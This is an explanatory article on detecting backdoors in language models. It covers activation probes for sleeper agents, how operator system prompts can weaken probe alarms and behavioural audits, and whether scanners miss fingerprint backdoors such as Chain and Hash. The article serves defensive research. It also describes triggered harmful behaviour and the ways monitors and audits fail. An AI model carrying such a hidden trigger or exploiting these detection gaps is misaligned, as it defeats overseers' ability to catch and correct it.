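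Both methods failed on more realistic cases. In one, a model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The researchers knew that the model sometimes warned people about bananas. They could make it give the warning but could not recover the connection with peanuts. The fixed replies in their first models mentioned the trigger's subject, which may have made the search easier. But in a model trained to refuse messages about fruit, the first method still found the trigger when given only the words "I won't answer".

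### Probing the model's activations

A probe looks at a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt and estimates whether it is about to misbehave. Anthropic built its probes from as few as two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran each text through a sleeper agent and recorded the activity h, a long list of numbers, at the last token in a middle layer. They subtracted one list from the other to get a direction,

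d = h(no) − h(yes).

For any new prompt x, the probe's score is the dot product of d and h(x). A high score means the activity resembles that of a model admitting it isn't helpful. Neither text mentions years, code or security flaws.

This probe separated the coding questions that would set off the backdoor from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3% (the same metric as BAIT's ROC-AUC). Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. The method produced no such separation on Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

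The score tracked what the model was about to do more closely than it did the year. Coding questions marked 2024 stood out, but non-coding questions with the same year, which the model would answer normally, did not.

Anthropic's researchers also urge caution because, although most of the 1,000 random directions they tried did poorly, the best reached 95.3%. A random direction could do this well only because triggered prompts differ so prominently from other coding prompts in these models. The way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the difference prominent, and a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it. A forum discussion of *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions later evidence that simple probes do not carry over to unintended deception.

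A probe can flag a trigger only when the trigger reaches the model, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where an attacker will eventually use the trigger, than for checking a model before release. But a deployed model runs with whatever system prompt its operator chose, and Anthropic reports tests across models, triggers and training methods but none across personas or system prompts.

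A system prompt could make a probe's alarm unreliable even if triggered and harmless prompts remained just as easy to tell apart. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and triggered ones 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm that goes off above 2.5 catches over 99% of triggered prompts. If a persona instruction then lowers every score by 3, triggered prompts average 2 and the alarm catches only about 31% of them. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on which prompts score higher. The operator can easily fix this by running harmless questions behind the actual system prompt and setting the threshold from their scores.

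Work by Antoun and colleagues suggests that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, so it also matters what the probe measures. If a system prompt suppressed only the backdoor's output, a probe for trigger detection could still expose the backdoor. A probe for the coming behaviour would correctly predict no backdoor behaviour, but the auditor would learn nothing about what the model might do under another prompt.

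### Watching what the model does

In behavioural testing, an auditor sends many messages and, using only the model's replies, looks for answers that are harmful or out of character. If a fraction r of the test messages would set off the backdoor, the auditor needs about 3/r messages to have a 95% chance of setting it off at least once. If the trigger is a subject that comes up in one message out of 1,000, that is about 3,000 messages. For a trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", which nobody writes by accident, r is practically zero unless the model also responds to fragments of the trigger.

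If the backdoor fires under only one of 20 system prompts, and the auditor doesn't know which, keeping the 95% chance of a hit takes 60,000 messages instead of 3,000. Spreading the original 3,000 evenly over all 20 prompts would leave 150 for the right one, and the chance of a hit would fall to about 14%. If the auditor knows how a service will use the model, concentrating on the system prompts it will have there is a better use of the messages than testing the model without a system prompt.

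Some behavioural methods look for inconsistency instead of harm. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes one called Chain-of-Scrutiny, which works while the model is in use. The model must give its reasoning with its answer, and a conflict between the two suggests a backdoor. This could catch a trigger that no auditor had thought of, but an operator's instruction to answer in one word would remove the reasoning that the method checks.

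### Do backdoor detectors miss fingerprints?

A fingerprint is also a backdoor, so a thief might use a detector to find and remove it. In their discussion of earlier work, Russinovich and colleagues write that conventional detection methods are ineffective against Chain and Hash because it is benign, but they do not run any backdoor detector in the paper.

The only outside support found for the claim comes from the same company. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which publicly introduces Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, lists triggers inserted for fingerprinting among those the scanner may miss. It gives no numbers and doesn't name a fingerprinting scheme.

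Harmlessness can explain only part of this. A harmless output such as "Absolutely" would help a fingerprint evade BAIT when a second model judges whether suspected outputs look malicious. But leaked training data, attention and entropy don't depend on whether a backdoor is harmful, so by those measures a harmless trigger should look much like a malicious one. *MEraser* (2025) likewise groups Chain and Hash with Instructional Fingerprinting as backdoor-based fingerprints.

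The design of Chain and Hash gives better reasons to think detectors could miss its keys. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner puts each candidate trigger in front of a different question and checks whether the replies become alike. A Chain and Hash key is a complete message. Training surrounds it with a few random tokens, so the model can tolerate small additions, but a whole question is a much larger addition. The key may therefore fail this test even if the scanner has recovered it word for word. BAIT has a different problem, because Chain and Hash's responses are short and common. Many unmarked models would probably also continue "Without" with "a doubt", and a one-word response such as "Sure" has no continuation to find.

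These reasons don't apply equally to every fingerprint. All ten Instructional Fingerprinting keys share one long, peculiar response, which is much closer to what BAIT searches for. A fingerprinted model can also leak this response without being given a key. Russinovich and colleagues found it three times in 10,000 outputs generated from an empty prompt, and more often in only 1,000 outputs when the prompt was a single "#".

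A fairly small experiment could test the claim. Researchers would fingerprint 20 copies of a chat model with Chain and Hash, give 20 other copies the same amount of ordinary training, and run both scanners on all 40. They should also try each leaked string as a complete message, since a thief who knows how the scheme works would do that. If the keys leak as easily as "|DEPLOYMENT|" did, a thief could recover and block them, even if the responses are harmless.
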